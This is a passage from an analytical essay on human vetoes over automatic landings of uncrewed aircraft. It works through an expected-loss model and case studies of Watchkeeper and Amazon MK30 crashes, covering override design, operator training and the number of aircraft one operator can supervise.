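p·(1−h)·C + p·h·g + (1−p)·f·g

The first part is the loss from failures that the operator misses, the second is the loss from justified interventions, and the third is the loss from false vetoes. Subtracting this total from p·C gives the condition for the veto to reduce the expected loss:

p·h·(C−g) > (1−p)·f·g

The left side is what the operator saves by stopping bad landings, and the right side is what the operator loses by stopping good ones. Rearranging the condition gives the highest acceptable cost of an intervention, as a share of the cost of a failed landing:

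g/C < p·h / (p·h + (1−p)·f)

The right side of this version also equals the share of vetoes that are justified. If one veto in 20 stops a landing that would have failed, the veto is worthwhile only when an intervention costs less than a twentieth as much as a failed landing.

The table applies the formula to one million landings, using invented values for how often the operator stops failing landings (h = 0.6) and good ones (f = 0.01). The failure rate in the first row is about the same as in the assisted landings that Backman and colleagues tested.

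| Chance of failure, p | Failing landings stopped | Good landings stopped | Highest acceptable g, as a share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 10,800 | 9,820 | 52% |
| 0.001 | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| 0.00001 | 6 | about 10,000 | 0.06% |

For an aircraft worth $1 million, assuming no other damage, the limit is about $57,000 per intervention when one landing in 1,000 fails and about $600 when one in 100,000 fails. Suppose a go-around costs $500 in fuel, time and wear and has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the aircraft. The crash risk adds $100, bringing the total to $600, so the veto would only just break even with the more reliable system.

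The result depends heavily on the risk of the intervention. If one intervention in 100 destroyed the aircraft, g would be at least 1 per cent of C. Ignoring the other costs, the veto would still cut the expected loss by about half when p was 0.001. When p was 0.00001, it would increase the expected loss about tenfold, because false vetoes would cause far more crashes than justified vetoes prevented.

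The formula assumes that stopping a failing landing costs as much on average as stopping a good one. An aircraft already in trouble may be more likely to crash during a go-around. If so, the calculation should use a higher g for justified vetoes than for false ones. A failed landing can also injure people on the ground, which makes C much larger than the price of the aircraft and may justify an expensive intervention.

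### Why better automation makes false vetoes matter more

Improving the system reduces the number of failures the operator can prevent but hardly changes the number of good landings the operator can interrupt. In the table, when the system's failure rate drops from one landing in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the number of failures the operator stops per million landings falls from 600 to six, while the number of good landings stopped stays at about 10,000.

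The same problem affects each decision. If q is the operator's estimate of the chance that the present landing will fail, the expected loss is q·C from continuing and g from aborting, where C is the loss from a failed landing and g is the loss from an intervention. The operator should therefore abort when q is greater than g/C. If g is 1 per cent of C, a 2 per cent chance of failure justifies an abort.

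Suppose the video picture lurches in 60 per cent of failing landings and 1 per cent of good ones. If the system fails once in 1,000 landings, a landing with a lurch has a 5.7 per cent chance of failing, and the operator should abort. If the system fails once in 100,000 landings, the chance is 0.06 per cent, and the operator should let the landing continue. The lurch looks the same in both cases, so an operator trained on the older system may keep aborting after an upgrade has made this the wrong choice.

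An organisation can reduce f. With g at 1 per cent of C, h at 0.6 and p at 0.00001, operators would have to stop fewer than one good landing in about 1,700. It can instead reduce g by making go-arounds safer and cheaper, for example by carrying more fuel and letting the system fly the climb. If g is low enough, false vetoes are tolerable even if they are common.

### When the operator and the system rely on the same sensor

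So far, the calculation has kept h constant as the system improves. But h may fall if the operator becomes inattentive or is looking at the same wrong data as the computer.

In the Fire Scout crash of November 2000, the computer used a false altimeter reading that showed the helicopter almost on the ground. An operator who checked only that reading would have been misled. The operator needed an independent source, such as a satellite height, a camera picture or a person watching from outside, rather than the same reading on a second screen. A video camera provides an independent check on a faulty altimeter, but not if the landing system steers by the same camera.

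Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 landings would fail without intervention. In 40 of them, a faulty sensor misleads both the system and the operator, who stops only two. The operator also stops 48 of the other 60, which have different causes. That makes 50 of the 100, so h is 0.5. If the operator still stops 1 per cent of good landings (f = 0.01), the veto is worthwhile as long as an intervention costs less than about 4.8 per cent of what a failed landing costs.

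The manufacturer then improves the software and eliminates 55 of the 60 failures that have other causes. The operator stops four of the remaining five and still stops two of the 40 sensor failures. That makes six out of 45, so h falls to 0.13 even though the operator is as attentive as before. The highest acceptable cost of an intervention falls to about 0.6 per cent of the cost of a failed landing, an eighth of the earlier limit. The limit fell this far, although the number of failures dropped by only about half, because the improvement mostly removed failures that the operator would have caught.

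In this example, giving the operator an independent height reading could help more than another software improvement. If the reading let the operator stop 30 of the 40 sensor failures instead of two, h would rise to 0.76 and the limit to about 3.3 per cent. A wrong reading could also cause false vetoes, so the organisation would have to measure f again.

### Estimating the two rates in a trial

Failed landings are too rare for an organisation to estimate h from normal operations, so it has to stage them in a simulator. If operators stop 30 of 50 staged failures, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 per cent. The staged failures should include some that cause errors in the display as well as the landing system, because a trial that uses only obvious faults will overestimate h.

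Measuring f takes many more landings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators stop fewer than one good landing in 1,700, a trial would need about 5,000 good landings with no false vetoes. Testers can't save time by filling the trial with failures, because this could make both h and f higher than in normal service. Operators who expect trouble watch more closely and may abort more readily.

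Records from normal service can help estimate f. When an operator stops a landing, the organisation can load the recorded position, speed, wind and sensor readings into a simulator and let the automatic landing continue, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their robot. If the simulated aircraft lands safely, the veto was probably false. The simulator has to reproduce the suspected fault as well as the flight path, or justified vetoes will look false.

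## Designing and training for aborts and overrides: three Watchkeeper crashes

A simulator trial can include only the failures its designers think of, and crashes reveal others. The crew's settings or commands contributed to the landing crashes of three Watchkeepers, WK031, WK006 and WK050. In the first two, the crew had selected Master Override, which suppresses every automatic abort, and the computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air. In the third, the computer failed to detect a real touchdown and began a go-around, and the pilot cut the engine.

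### How the computer registered touchdowns in the air

A prototype Watchkeeper had a switch on its main landing gear to detect touchdown. Thales chose to use software instead because the same switch had sometimes failed on the Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's forerunner, and rough landing strips were likely to damage it. The nose gear still has a switch, but it only keeps the laser and radar from operating on the ground. According to the Defence Safety Authority, the flight computer does not use it to detect a landing.

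The software subtracts one measurement from another:

touchdown value = vertical acceleration − pitch rate

The vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, is zero in steady flight and positive when something pushes the aircraft upwards, as the runway does at touchdown. The pitch rate, in degrees per second, is negative when the nose is dropping. If the value stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registers a touchdown.

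Suppose the runway accelerates the aircraft upward at 4 metres per second squared while the nose drops at 5 degrees per second. The value is 4 − (−5) = 9, and the computer correctly registers a landing. If the aircraft instead lowers its nose sharply in flight, at 12 degrees per second, the load on the wings falls and the acceleration might be −3. The value is then −3 − (−12), which is also 9.

The designers guarded against this by starting the test only when the laser altimeters showed a height of 1 metre, but this protection fails if the height reading is false.

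After the first touchdown, the computer checks for a bounce. It registers one if the load on the aircraft falls about 8 per cent below normal, and treats it as over when the load rises about 10 per cent above normal. It then sets the aircraft's state to "on ground" and stops checking for bounces. The "on ground" state does not affect the flight until the semi-flare at 7 metres, when the computer starts the post-landing steps and pushes the nose down to press the nose wheel onto the runway. An error that arises at 100 metres can therefore stay hidden until the last two seconds.

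### WK031, October 2014

WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, on 16 October 2014. Its crew were civilian contractors, including two experienced former RAF pilots, according to BBC News' *Aberporth airfield crash drone scrapped, says MoD report*. The weather worsened during the flight, and the crew feared the aircraft would fly into a thunderstorm. They overrode part of the automatic landing system, presumably to stop the aircraft from aborting the landing and climbing back into the storm. When the aircraft was 10 to 15 feet above the ground, its nose dropped suddenly and it hit the runway. The investigators concluded that the crew's precautions had led to the false landing, FlightGlobal reports.

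The Defence Safety Authority's later inquiry into WK006 helps to explain how Master Override contributed to the WK031 crash. Under Master Override, the touchdown detection window opens at 20 metres instead of 1 if the laser altimeters are faulty or disagree. This happened on WK031, which then registered its false touchdown. Without the override, the altimeter problem would have made the computer abort the landing.

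Master Override also gave rough air much more time to trigger a false touchdown detection. At its usual rate of descent, Watchkeeper takes about 18 seconds to reach the runway from 20 metres. The usual limit of 2.8 seconds would end the landing long before then, so a window that opens at 20 metres works only if that limit is suppressed.

The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident*, published in August 2016, found that the computer had worked "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, said its logic "was not fit for purpose", according to International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. By the time the report came out, WK006 had also crashed after a false touchdown.

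### WK006, November 2015

On 2 November 2015, an Army crew flew WK006 in fog from Boscombe Down, Wiltshire. The flight was practice for a pilot and a payload operator who had finished their Watchkeeper course less than three weeks earlier. Each had flown the aircraft for just under 50 hours, and the captain, an instructor, had flown it for 92. The captain and the officer who authorised the flight saw the weather as a chance to show the new operators how the system worked in poor conditions. When the aircraft returned to land, the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The radar beside the runway was out of order, so the aircraft would land by satellite navigation.

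Before the first approach, the crew selected the "Altitude Deviation" override. Their reference cards recommended this when there was cloud at the connect point, where the landing begins, because cloud could trigger false ground warnings. As the aircraft passed that point, its laser altimeters read 0.53 and 0.85 metres, although it was more than 300 feet up. The inquiry concluded that the lasers had reflected off the cloud below. The altimeters were unlikely to measure the ground from there in any weather, because their manufacturer gives an effective range of up to 50 metres and the connect point was at about 110 metres.

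The readings opened the touchdown-detection window. After 2.8 seconds without a landing, the computer aborted and displayed "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". The same thing happened on the second approach, but the computer also registered a touchdown and a bounce before it aborted. The aircraft had reached the connect point above the landing slope, so it pitched down sharply to meet the slope, and this manoeuvre pushed the touchdown value above 7.

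The crew discussed the problem with the authorising officer and selected Master Override less than three minutes after the second abort. The flight computer recorded the third approach in detail:

| Time before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62 seconds | 362 ft (110 m) | Altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 m; detection window opens |
| 61 seconds | Above 325 ft | Computer registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
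| 59 seconds | Above 325 ft | "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" appears; Master Override suppresses the abort |
| 58.5 seconds | 325 ft (99 m) | State changes to "on ground" and stays there |
| 22.5 seconds | 136 ft (41 m) | Altimeters read 0.58 and 1.61 m; Master Override suppresses another abort |
| 1.7 seconds | 23 ft (7 m) | Semi-flare begins, then gives way at once to "ground contact" |
| 1.5 seconds | Below 23 ft | Tail surfaces push the nose down |
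| 0 | 0 | Aircraft hits the ground 35 degrees nose-down |

The aircraft flew a normal approach for almost the whole minute. It struck the runway just over 100 metres short of its planned touchdown point and slid for about 120 metres. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

### Whether an abort would have saved WK006

The crew's own abort still worked, and the inquiry states that aborting a landing for any reason resets the touchdown state to "in air". An abort during the 57 seconds between the timeout caution and the semi-flare would therefore probably have saved the aircraft on that approach. This is an inference from the design, but the second approach supports it, because the computer had registered a false touchdown and a bounce then too, and the aircraft climbed away normally after the abort.

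The crew had enough time to abort but lacked a good reason to. An operator who took 17 seconds to act, as the external pilot at Lydd did, would still have had 40 seconds to spare. But the crew had just chosen a setting meant to keep the aircraft from aborting, and they had already seen the same caution on two approaches that ended safely.

An abort would also have solved only part of the problem, because the cloud would still have been at the connect point on the next approach. But the crew had time to wait, since the aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. They could also have planned a different route to the runway. The panel thought a false touchdown might be less likely if the last waypoints were placed so that the aircraft was already on the slope.

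### WK050, June 2018

On 13 June 2018, WK050 touched down beyond its planned point at Aberporth and veered to the right. The system automatically aborted the landing as the aircraft neared the end of the runway. The pilot thought the aircraft was still on the ground and cut the engine when it was 40 feet (12 metres) up. According to BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, it glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point. A school less than a mile away was holding its sports day.

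The BBC quotes the official report's finding that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". The report also found that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around and could have made another approach. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reverses this, implying that the go-around would have succeeded if the crew had taken control. That version would blame the crash on too little human intervention, which contradicts the finding about the engine cut.

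The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report after a freedom of information request, but withheld some technical details to protect a contractor's commercial interests. Outsiders therefore know more about what the crew did wrong than about why the computer failed to detect the touchdown.

### Two opposite errors

The crew of WK006 used an override to remove an abort that was protecting the aircraft, which let a bad landing continue. The pilot of WK050 cut the engine, which stopped a go-around that was rescuing the aircraft. A general instruction to trust the system more, or to intervene more readily, would therefore have helped one crew and misled the other.

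In both cases, the computer's information about the ground was wrong, but its abort was still safe. WK006 was nowhere near the ground when the timeout occurred, and a crew could reasonably have treated the timeout as a nuisance. Yet the abort also cleared the false touchdown. WK050 had landed, so an abort for lack of a touchdown was unnecessary, but once the aircraft was climbing, continuing the climb was the safest course. An operator deciding whether to override or stop an abort should therefore give more weight to what will happen if it goes ahead than to whether it was justified.

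The consequences of a go-around depend on the circumstances. For WK031, it might have meant flying into a thunderstorm. For WK006, it meant using a small part of a large fuel supply. For WK050, it meant another approach, whereas cutting the engine at 40 feet made a crash almost certain. In the expected-loss calculation, cutting the engine in the air causes nearly as great a loss as a failed landing, so it is justified only when the crew is almost sure that something at least as bad will happen otherwise.

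### Limiting what an override removes

The touchdown timeout that stopped WK006 twice has no override of its own, so the crew had to use Master Override, which removed all the other checks as well. One of these, which requires the two altimeters to agree within 20 centimetres, would probably have saved the aircraft. At the underrun point, 22.5 seconds before impact, the altimeters differed by about a metre, and both readings were far below the true height of 41 metres. With that check active, the computer would have aborted the landing. An override for the timeout alone would have been risky, but less so than removing every check at once.

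The crew had already selected the "Altitude Deviation" override. Without it, the false altimeter readings would have triggered a ground-proximity abort on the first two approaches. The crew were following the routine procedure for low cloud on their reference cards, and the Defence Safety Authority found that this procedure had led them to expect a safe landing at the first attempt. The override then stayed on for the rest of the flight. If overrides lapsed after each approach, crews would have to decide each time whether they still needed them.

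A designer can also separate the decision to continue a landing from the actions that are safe only on the ground. The crew of WK006 wanted the aircraft to keep descending, but no override should have allowed its nose to be pushed down in the air. The computer could have compared the laser readings with the satellite or barometric height at the connect point, as it does with satellite height later in the approach. The panel thought the laser altimeters acceptable if the computer used them together with other height information. It recommended changing the software so that the aircraft could not register a touchdown, or begin its post-landing actions, while still airborne. Such a check would not abort the landing, so the crew would not need to override it.

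Rules for using an override can be as important as its design. The crew of WK031 faced at least a plausible danger of the kind Master Override is meant for, but the panel called its selection on WK006 premature. An operating organisation could require the captain to name the danger that another go-around would create before selecting the override, which a captain would have struggled to do in WK006's case.

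### Guarding commands that cannot be reversed

WK050's engine cut needed a different safeguard. The control station could, for instance, require a second press to cut the engine when the aircraft is in the air. Confirming would take perhaps a second, and the prompt would alert a crew who thought the aircraft was on the ground that it was flying.

The safeguard would need a reliable way to tell whether the aircraft had landed. The computer's touchdown state would have worked on WK050, where the computer had registered no landing, but on WK006 the safeguard would have treated the aircraft as safely on the ground for most of the final minute. Satellite height would have been correct, or nearly so, in both cases. The safeguard should delay the command without blocking it, because a crew may need to bring down an aircraft that is heading towards people.

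On 11 December 2025, a fixed-wing aircraft was on a civil test flight over Salisbury Plain when a fault in its navigation module caused it to leave its permitted area, according to the official British report *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A*. Its controllers lost command of it, and the flight was terminated in an emergency once they had confirmed that the aircraft was over a safe area. Terminating the flight reduced the aircraft to wreckage in order to protect people on the ground.

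The people involved in this case checked the aircraft's position before using an irreversible command, whereas the pilot of WK050 acted on a mistaken idea of where the aircraft was. However, this was not a landing, and one case cannot show how often such interventions succeed. After the 2025 accident, the operating organisation added a way to switch to other navigation sources, which might make intervention unnecessary. It also changed the display to alert the operator clearly when position data is faulty, which would help the operator judge whether to intervene.

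### What the displays and manuals left out

The caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" appeared on all three of WK006's approaches. It meant that the computer had aborted the landing on the first two, but on the third that Master Override had prevented an abort and the landing was continuing. A useful caution would have shown both the failed check and the aircraft's next action, for example "No touchdown detected. Abort suppressed. Landing continues."

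The display also gave a stronger clue. For about two seconds, while the aircraft was more than 300 feet up, it showed the words "Air Jump", Watchkeeper's term for a bounce. An operator who knew the term could have worked out that the computer had registered a touchdown. If the display had then kept showing "on ground" next to a height of 325 feet, even an operator who did not know how the software detected a landing would have had nearly a minute to see the contradiction.

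The manuals gave crews little help in interpreting such messages. The panel found that the technical publication for Watchkeeper had too little information about landing and was unsuitable as a manual for aircrew. Its low-cloud procedure also differed from the one on the reference cards. The investigators had to read the software specification to find out how the computer detected touchdown, and they had to do so under the supervision of Thales and the aircraft's manufacturer because another company, Elbit, owned the document.

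The panel wanted an aircrew manual in the control station, with a full description of the landing logic and the exact wording of every warning. It also wanted someone to identify all the ways the computer could register a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air. This was better than only telling crews to avoid Master Override in cloud, because that rule would not prepare them for other causes of a false touchdown signal.

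Some of the necessary information already existed. In February 2015, after the loss of WK031, the head of the Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice about Watchkeeper, and in March Thales gave a briefing on how the crew had used Master Override. A weather restriction was also in force at West Wales Airport, where contractors flew the aircraft. But nobody told the official responsible for the airworthiness of Watchkeeper as a type, and the Army's own documents set no limits on cloud or visibility for landing. They even described Watchkeeper as an "all-weather system", a phrase the panel wanted removed.

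Two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017, though not while landing. The inquiries led Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, to criticize Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding the aircraft. According to Janes, Felton also accused them of giving crews "a disproportionate level of complexity" and of using simulation too little.

### Time pressure that was partly imagined

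WK006's crew had a landing slot from 15:30 to 16:00 and selected Master Override at 15:45. The captain reported feeling pressure to land before the crew's duty period ended, although it ran until about 19:00. Darkness was a more substantial concern, because sunset was at 16:43 and neither the crew nor the ground team was used to recovering the aircraft at night.

Because of the weather, no other aircraft had planned to use the airfield, and the inquiry thought air traffic control would most likely have extended the slot. But the crew had come to believe that the controllers were annoyed. The pilot had tried to warn them that the approach might end in a go-around and had asked for a "low approach", which they refused because the circuit was closed to such practice flying. The crew thought the controllers suspected them of flying circuits on purpose, but nothing the controllers said on the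 recordings supports this.

Recordings from the control station show that the crew never discussed waiting for a gap in the cloud. They also didn't call the Met Office. A display of the remaining fuel, daylight and duty time would have shown them that they had about an hour before sunset and several hours of fuel. Even if the weather had not improved, waiting would have given them time to ask for help.

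The authorising officer was in the control station and available to help, but did not put on a headset and so could not fully follow the crew's problem or assess their plan. This officer had flown Watchkeeper for 435 hours and had taken a general course on authorising flights, but had no training specific to authorising Watchkeeper flights. The unit's flying supervisor first learned of the problem when the aircraft crashed. The panel noted that RAF Reaper crews routinely consult their chain of command and the manufacturer about unusual problems. An organisation that wants a second opinion before a crew uses Master Override has to decide who gives it, train that person and make sure they can hear the crew's discussion.

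### Practising the decision in a simulator

The crew of WK006 had substantial simulator time, with 78 hours for the pilot and 141 for the captain. To prepare crews to use a veto, those hours need to include landings in which the obvious response is wrong, and the simulator needs to reproduce the software's actual behaviour. If the simulator never registers a false touchdown, crews could learn to treat Master Override as a dependable way to land an aircraft.

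Instructors could build two exercises from the three crashes. In the first, low cloud causes repeated timeouts while the aircraft still has plenty of fuel. The crew should consider waiting, changing the route and asking for advice before they select any override. If they select Master Override, the instructor can let the approach continue to the semi-flare so that they see the result. In the second, the aircraft lands long and then begins to climb. The crew should check the height and flight mode and leave the engine running. Some runs should include a real runaway on the ground, where cutting the engine is correct. Otherwise, the crew will learn never to cut it.

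The panel also recommended equipment to replay a flight in the control station for debriefing. An instructor could pause the replay of WK006's third approach when the timeout caution appears and ask the operator what the aircraft will do next. An operator who answers "go around" has not noticed the effect of Master Override, while one who answers "land" has noticed it but missed the false touchdown.

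## Deciding when to land with no human veto

An organisation that doubts whether its operators will stop the right landings can do without the veto, but something else then has to catch the failures an operator might have caught. Whether this makes landings safer depends on how many failures the veto was preventing and how well its replacement works.

### When a veto achieves little

A veto prevents a failure only if the link is up, the fault leaves enough time and the operator is watching the right aircraft. Suppose the link works in 95 per cent of failing landings, 40 per cent of faults appear early enough for an abort, and an operator with many aircraft is watching the right one 20 per cent of the time. If these conditions are independent, the operator could stop 7.6 per cent of failing landings (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.2). An operator who decides correctly four times out of five would stop about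 6 per cent, a tenth of the share assumed in the earlier break-even calculation.

With these invented figures, a perfect link would hardly help, but an alarm that drew the operator's attention to the right aircraft 80 per cent of the time would quadruple the share. If no affordable change raises the share much, the organisation has good reason to spend its money on the aircraft instead.

The equipment for intervening can also cause accidents. A Phoenix Wings Orca, an electric drone, crashed on its approach to a site beside Coventry Hospital in England. The AAIB found that a safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm" when the aircraft took off. Because of this setting and a software bug, the motors lost power as soon as the aircraft came within range of the controller. The aircraft stalled and fell from 60 metres, and its emergency parachute was disabled too. Removing the hand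 controller would have prevented this accident, but it would also have removed a safeguard against other failures.

Operators sometimes decide that intervening is the worse choice. During one drone light show, several aircraft collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. According to Unmanned Airspace, the operator considered the steps needed to pause the show and recover the other aircraft, and judged it safer to let them finish. They landed without further trouble. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *SWISSDRONES OPERATING AG SDO 50 V2* describes an unmanned helicopter that touched the ground during a manual landing and climbed again to about 10 feet. The operator shut down the engine, and the helicopter landed hard and damaged its tail. The operator had not engaged the automatic landing function, which the flight manual did not tell operators to use.

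### Hazards that a person may notice first

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Amazon's planning software routes its drones around known obstacles using a detailed model of the area, but the model can miss a crane that arrives after it is made. The crane's operator felt the first impact and was investigating when the second drone struck, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The operator, on the ground, knew about the hazard but had no way to stop the second drone. Neither drone was landing, but a landing system that relies on a similar model can also miss a new obstacle.

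A child running into the landing area is even harder for a remote operator to deal with. Suppose a small multirotor is descending at 2 metres per second. With a direct link and a five-second response, the operator needs about 15 metres of height to stop it, as calculated earlier. In the 7.5 seconds the aircraft would take to descend that far, a child running at 3 metres per second can cover more than 20 metres, so the operator would have to watch an area wider than many gardens. An onboard detector that reacted in half a second could stop the same aircraft from about 5 metres up, so it would need to watch only about 8 metres in each direction.

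However, the detector must recognise a child, and its designers must have anticipated everything else that might matter. A person who sees a ball roll across the lawn may expect a child to run after it, and so stop the landing before there is anyone to detect.

Many delivery companies avoid the problem by not landing at the customer's home. Alphabet's Wing hovers about 23 feet up and lowers the package on a tether, according to DroneXL's *Wing* (2026). The aircraft lands only at its base, where the company can control who is nearby. An organisation that can keep people out of the landing area has a much better case for fully automatic landing.

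### What has to replace the operator

*Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) describes a system in which one operator supervises several small drones. Ljungren and McLaughlin began with a safety analysis, listed the tasks that would need the operator's attention, and automated as many as they could. The table lists the main automatic responses and one way each could still fail.

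| Event | Automatic response | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link fails or degrades | Return to a predefined safe landing zone | Something may have blocked the zone since planning |
| Satellite navigation fault | Land using height from air pressure | The nearest ground may be unsuitable |
| Battery low | Return to the safe landing zone | A wrong battery reading may leave too little power |
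| Battery critical | Controlled landing | People may be underneath |
| Aircraft nears the edge of its area | Geofence, a programmed boundary, keeps it inside | A false position also shifts the boundary |
| Another aircraft broadcasts its position nearby | Descend to a safe altitude | Aircraft that do not broadcast go undetected |

The designers must also rank these responses, because two events can happen together and, in a fully automatic landing, nobody can settle the conflict during the flight. For example, a drone returning after a lost link should land early if its battery becomes critical.

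Even with all these functions, Ljungren and McLaughlin expected the operator to stay ready to take control. To let one person supervise more aircraft, they recommended adding systems that detect people on the ground and avoid obstacles missing from the map. An aircraft would need these systems to detect the child and avoid the crane.

A computer can compare sensor readings in place of an operator. Suppose three sensors each wrongly register a touchdown once in 1,000 landings, and the computer acts only when two agree. If their errors are independent, the computer acts wrongly in about three landings per million. But if a shared cause, such as mud or a software error, makes two sensors wrong at once in one of every 10,000 landings, that figure rises to about 103 per million. Designers therefore gain more from using different kinds of sensors than from using several copies of one.

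The last protection is to make a failed landing less harmful. In Ljungren and McLaughlin's design, a drone making an emergency landing slows down so that its energy is below a set threshold for serious injury by the time it is 10 feet above the ground. Halving the descent speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. Slowing down this way requires working motors. If they stop, a parachute can slow the fall, provided that it still works and the aircraft is high enough for it to open. On the Orca, whatever stopped the motors also disabled the parachute.

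The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, another delivery company, applies the same principle of independence to unpaid flights in restricted areas. Each aircraft needs an independent flight termination system that can still bring it down safely within the area if the command system fails. A failure on one aircraft must not affect the others. The crew must test the termination system and the geofence before every flight.

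### A delivery flight by the MK30

The MK30 weighs up to 83 pounds (38 kilograms) and has six propellers. Before take-off, planning software sets its route and keeps it apart from the routes of other drones, according to the FAA. The aircraft then climbs vertically from its base, tips into forward flight and cruises on its wings at up to 73 miles per hour.

At the customer's address, the drone returns to vertical flight and hovers. The planning software has no data on what is in the yard that day, so the drone checks the delivery spot itself. Amazon tested this by pulling a toy off the spot with a rope, as a moving obstacle. If the spot is clear, the drone drops the package from about 13 feet, then flies back to base and lands.

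Amazon also tested how the aircraft handled failures. In one set of tests, engineers used software to stop a motor or propeller, and the aircraft had to return and land on a pad reserved for such cases. In another, they disabled the main flight computer to check that a backup would take over.

If the MK30 cannot continue, it makes what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". It changes to vertical flight, scans the ground and chooses a clear place to land. Bad weather, obstacles, other aircraft and multiple system failures can trigger this. In September 2026 one MK30 landed on a grass verge beside a road in Baton Rouge and another on a lawn in Waco, Texas, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026). No injuries were reported, and Amazon has not said what triggered either landing. Nobody has cleared the ground for a contingency landing, so the aircraft needs to detect people better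 than it does for a routine landing at the base.

A test in Oregon in February 2025 shows how one automatic response can create another hazard. Testers placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended to avoid it, but struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Ljungren and McLaughlin's drones stay at least about 30 feet above obstacles when they descend to avoid another aircraft, which prevents this kind of collision. A command to stop the motors could have helped after the MK30 hit the cart, but only while the aircraft was on the ground.

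DroneXL found no mention of a parachute in any published filing or specification for the MK30. Zipline's newer delivery drone has one, and Wing relies on a light airframe. Wing's smaller model weighs at most 14 pounds. Ignoring air resistance, an MK30 falling from the same height has more than five times as much energy. This makes it especially important to prevent an engine cut in the air on the MK30.

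### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone returned to its landing pad at the company's test range in Oregon and cut power to all six propellers 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Both crashed. Faulty readings from lidar, which measures height by timing reflected laser pulses, had made the software register a landing, according to NTSB documents cited in *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025, reprinted from Bloomberg).

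The NTSB's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication that resulted from a recent software update and led to the loss of power. According to Bloomberg, the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, and the drones were flying through light rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The two accounts differ on whether rain could have triggered the bad readings, but both trace the crashes to false height information after an update.

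Once the power was off, a veto could not have saved either aircraft. Ignoring air resistance, the first took 3.7 seconds to reach the ground and the second took 3.4. At the average one-click speed from the Reaper simulator, a command sent over a direct link would have arrived after about 3.1 seconds, when the first aircraft was 19 metres up and falling at 30 metres per second. Even if its motors had restarted instantly, they would have needed a thrust of about three and a half times the aircraft's weight to stop it before it hit the ground. The second aircraft, with less than 9 metres left, would have needed a thrust of more than six times its weight.

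An attentive operator might have vetoed the landing before the power cut if the display had shown a height near zero while the satellite height was still above 50 metres, provided that the false reading lasted long enough. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not give its duration. A computer could compare the two heights in a fraction of a second and keep the motors running until they agreed.

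Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a check of this kind. Besides its lidar, it had two metal prongs underneath that moved when they touched the ground, and it registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. If neither prong had moved, a false lidar reading alone would not have registered as a landing. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. Its spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting misleading, said the company had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors, and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. Contact switches do fail, which is why Thales left them out of Watchkeeper's touchdown check, but a switch that fails occasionally can still be useful if its readings are checked against other sensors.

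The spokesperson said Amazon now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025.

In the four minutes between the crashes, an operator who saw the first drone fall could also have told the second to stay away from the landing pad until the cause was clearer, if it had enough battery and the control station offered such a command. The operator would only have needed to recognise that an identical aircraft with the same software might have the same fault, without understanding the fault itself.

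Software updates also weaken the evidence for doing without a veto. By early 2025 Amazon had made 5,166 test flights. Even if all had ended safely, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,700. An update that affects landing makes those earlier flights less relevant. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) describes Wing's software development as moving at a monthly rate. An organisation with no veto could load each update onto a few aircraft and fly them over closed ground before updating the rest.

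### One operator and many aircraft

Raju gives Wing's limits as 32 aircraft per operator under US air carrier rules and 100 under US small drone rules. In Australia the limit was 50, but Wing has since ended its service there, according to Australian Aviation's *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*. Zipline (2026) lists an approval for 100 aircraft per operator, although its November 2025 waiver for restricted areas allows only 10. Amazon does not appear to have published a ratio. These are legal maximums, and operators may normally supervise fewer aircraft.

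At such ratios, no operator can watch every landing. Wing's drones cruise at 104 kilometres per hour and deliver up to 10 kilometres away, so the longest round trip takes about 12 minutes. With 32 aircraft constantly in the air, one lands about every 22 seconds, and with 100, one lands about every 7 seconds. Shorter trips would make landings more frequent.

An operator can cope if the system alerts them only when something is wrong. Suppose it raises an alert on one landing in 1,000. With 100 aircraft making a total of 500 landings an hour, the operator gets an alert every two hours on average. If each alert takes a minute to resolve, another will arrive during that minute less than 1 per cent of the time. But this assumes that faults occur independently. Bad weather, a navigation outage or a faulty update can affect many aircraft at once, leaving the operator less time for each.

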